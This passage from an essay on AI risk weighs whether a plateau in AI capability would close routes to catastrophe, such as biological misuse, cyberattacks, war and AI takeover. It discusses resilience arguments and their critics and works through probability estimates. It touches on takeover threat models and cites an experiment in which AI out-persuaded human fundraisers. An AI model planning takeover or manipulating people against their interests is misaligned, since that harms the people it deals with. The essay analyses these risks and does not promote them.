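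In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and he puts the likely range at 10 to 20. If a person with measles infects about 15 others, a factor of 18 would bring that number below one and the outbreak would die out, but a factor of 10 would leave it at 1.5 and the outbreak would grow. The figures are guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone adopts the measures.

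In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan point to computer security, where software that finds flaws far faster than people has been free to download for years and has helped defenders more than attackers. They admit that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites. They also accept that attackers, unlike companies, don't need years to adopt a new technology, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended. They worry most that governments have invested too little in resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) shares this priority and wants resilience at the core of national AI strategy.

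Their critics mostly dispute the assumption that AI will stay limited. AI Futures Project compares ordinary security measures to a good password, which stops petty criminals but not a determined intelligence service, and expects AI to become more like the intelligence service. But it concedes that such measures might work indefinitely if AI stayed unintelligent and did little on its own initiative. AI would stay that way under a low plateau, so this criticism is much weaker at the lower two heights but just as strong at the upper two.

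Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, sets out the historical argument that attack and defence reach a new balance, as guns and armour did, and asks what happens if that argument is wrong. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he is concerned that AI develops abilities that even its makers didn't foresee. Cappelen and colleagues have a similar worry about the time between a new ability appearing and safety measures catching up. A plateau would reduce both problems because fewer new abilities would appear, though people would keep finding uses for old ones.

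Some objections apply even if AI has stalled. *AI is not normal technology* regards biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk, and a single failure of the defences against them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. It also argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are failing. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI raised three times as much for charity as professional canvassers is evidence against this, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very mild sacrifice.

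Defenders may also be slower than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, and that its chief executive thinks such defences could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change its methods in a week. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations* adds that adaptation takes institutions and money that many countries lack. An infection that starts in a country with weak defences can still spread to countries with stronger ones.

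Resilience is therefore most convincing against cyberattacks during a long plateau, because a software maker can send one repair to every user almost for free. It is less certain against pathogens, because governments must pay for better ventilation and disease monitoring before an outbreak. It offers the least protection against war, the one route open at both of the lower heights. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave military AI out of their essay, so their case for calm doesn't cover that route.

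### The chance that every route is closed

Nobody knows the requirements exactly, so each entry in the table could be wrong. Suppose that three routes have chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of being closed at some height. The chance that all three are closed can't be more than 0.2, because that is the chance for the route most likely to be open. If the three are independent, it is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108

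The estimates for these routes are probably not independent, because the same mistake can affect several of them. If tests exaggerate what AI can do outside the laboratory, AI is further than it appears from meeting the requirements for biological misuse, cyberattacks and takeover. If useful robots prove harder to build than engineers expect, gradual disempowerment, an automated army and a lasting takeover all become less likely. A government too slow to screen orders for synthetic DNA is probably also slow to protect its power grid.

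A small example gives the size of the effect. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is weaker than tests suggest. If it is, the three routes have chances of 1, 0.9 and 0.35 of being closed. If it is as strong as it looks, the chances are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, but the chance that all three are closed is now

0.5 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.35) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

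which is half as much again as under independence.

Routes can also be negatively correlated. The spread of open-weight models makes misuse easier and domination by one group harder, so if one of these routes is closed, the other is more likely to be open. This lowers the chance that all routes are closed, possibly below what it would be if they were independent.

In every case, the chance that a plateau closes every route can't exceed its chance of closing the route least likely to be closed. Becoming certain that the route at 0.9 would be closed would raise the figure that assumes independence only from 0.108 to 0.12, while raising the route at 0.2 to 0.4 would double it. For a plateau at the autumn 2026 height, the route least likely to be closed is probably war through mistaken escalation. If that route has only a 5% chance of being closed, the chance that the plateau closes every route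 is at most 5%, even if it were proved that AI will never be able to plan a takeover.
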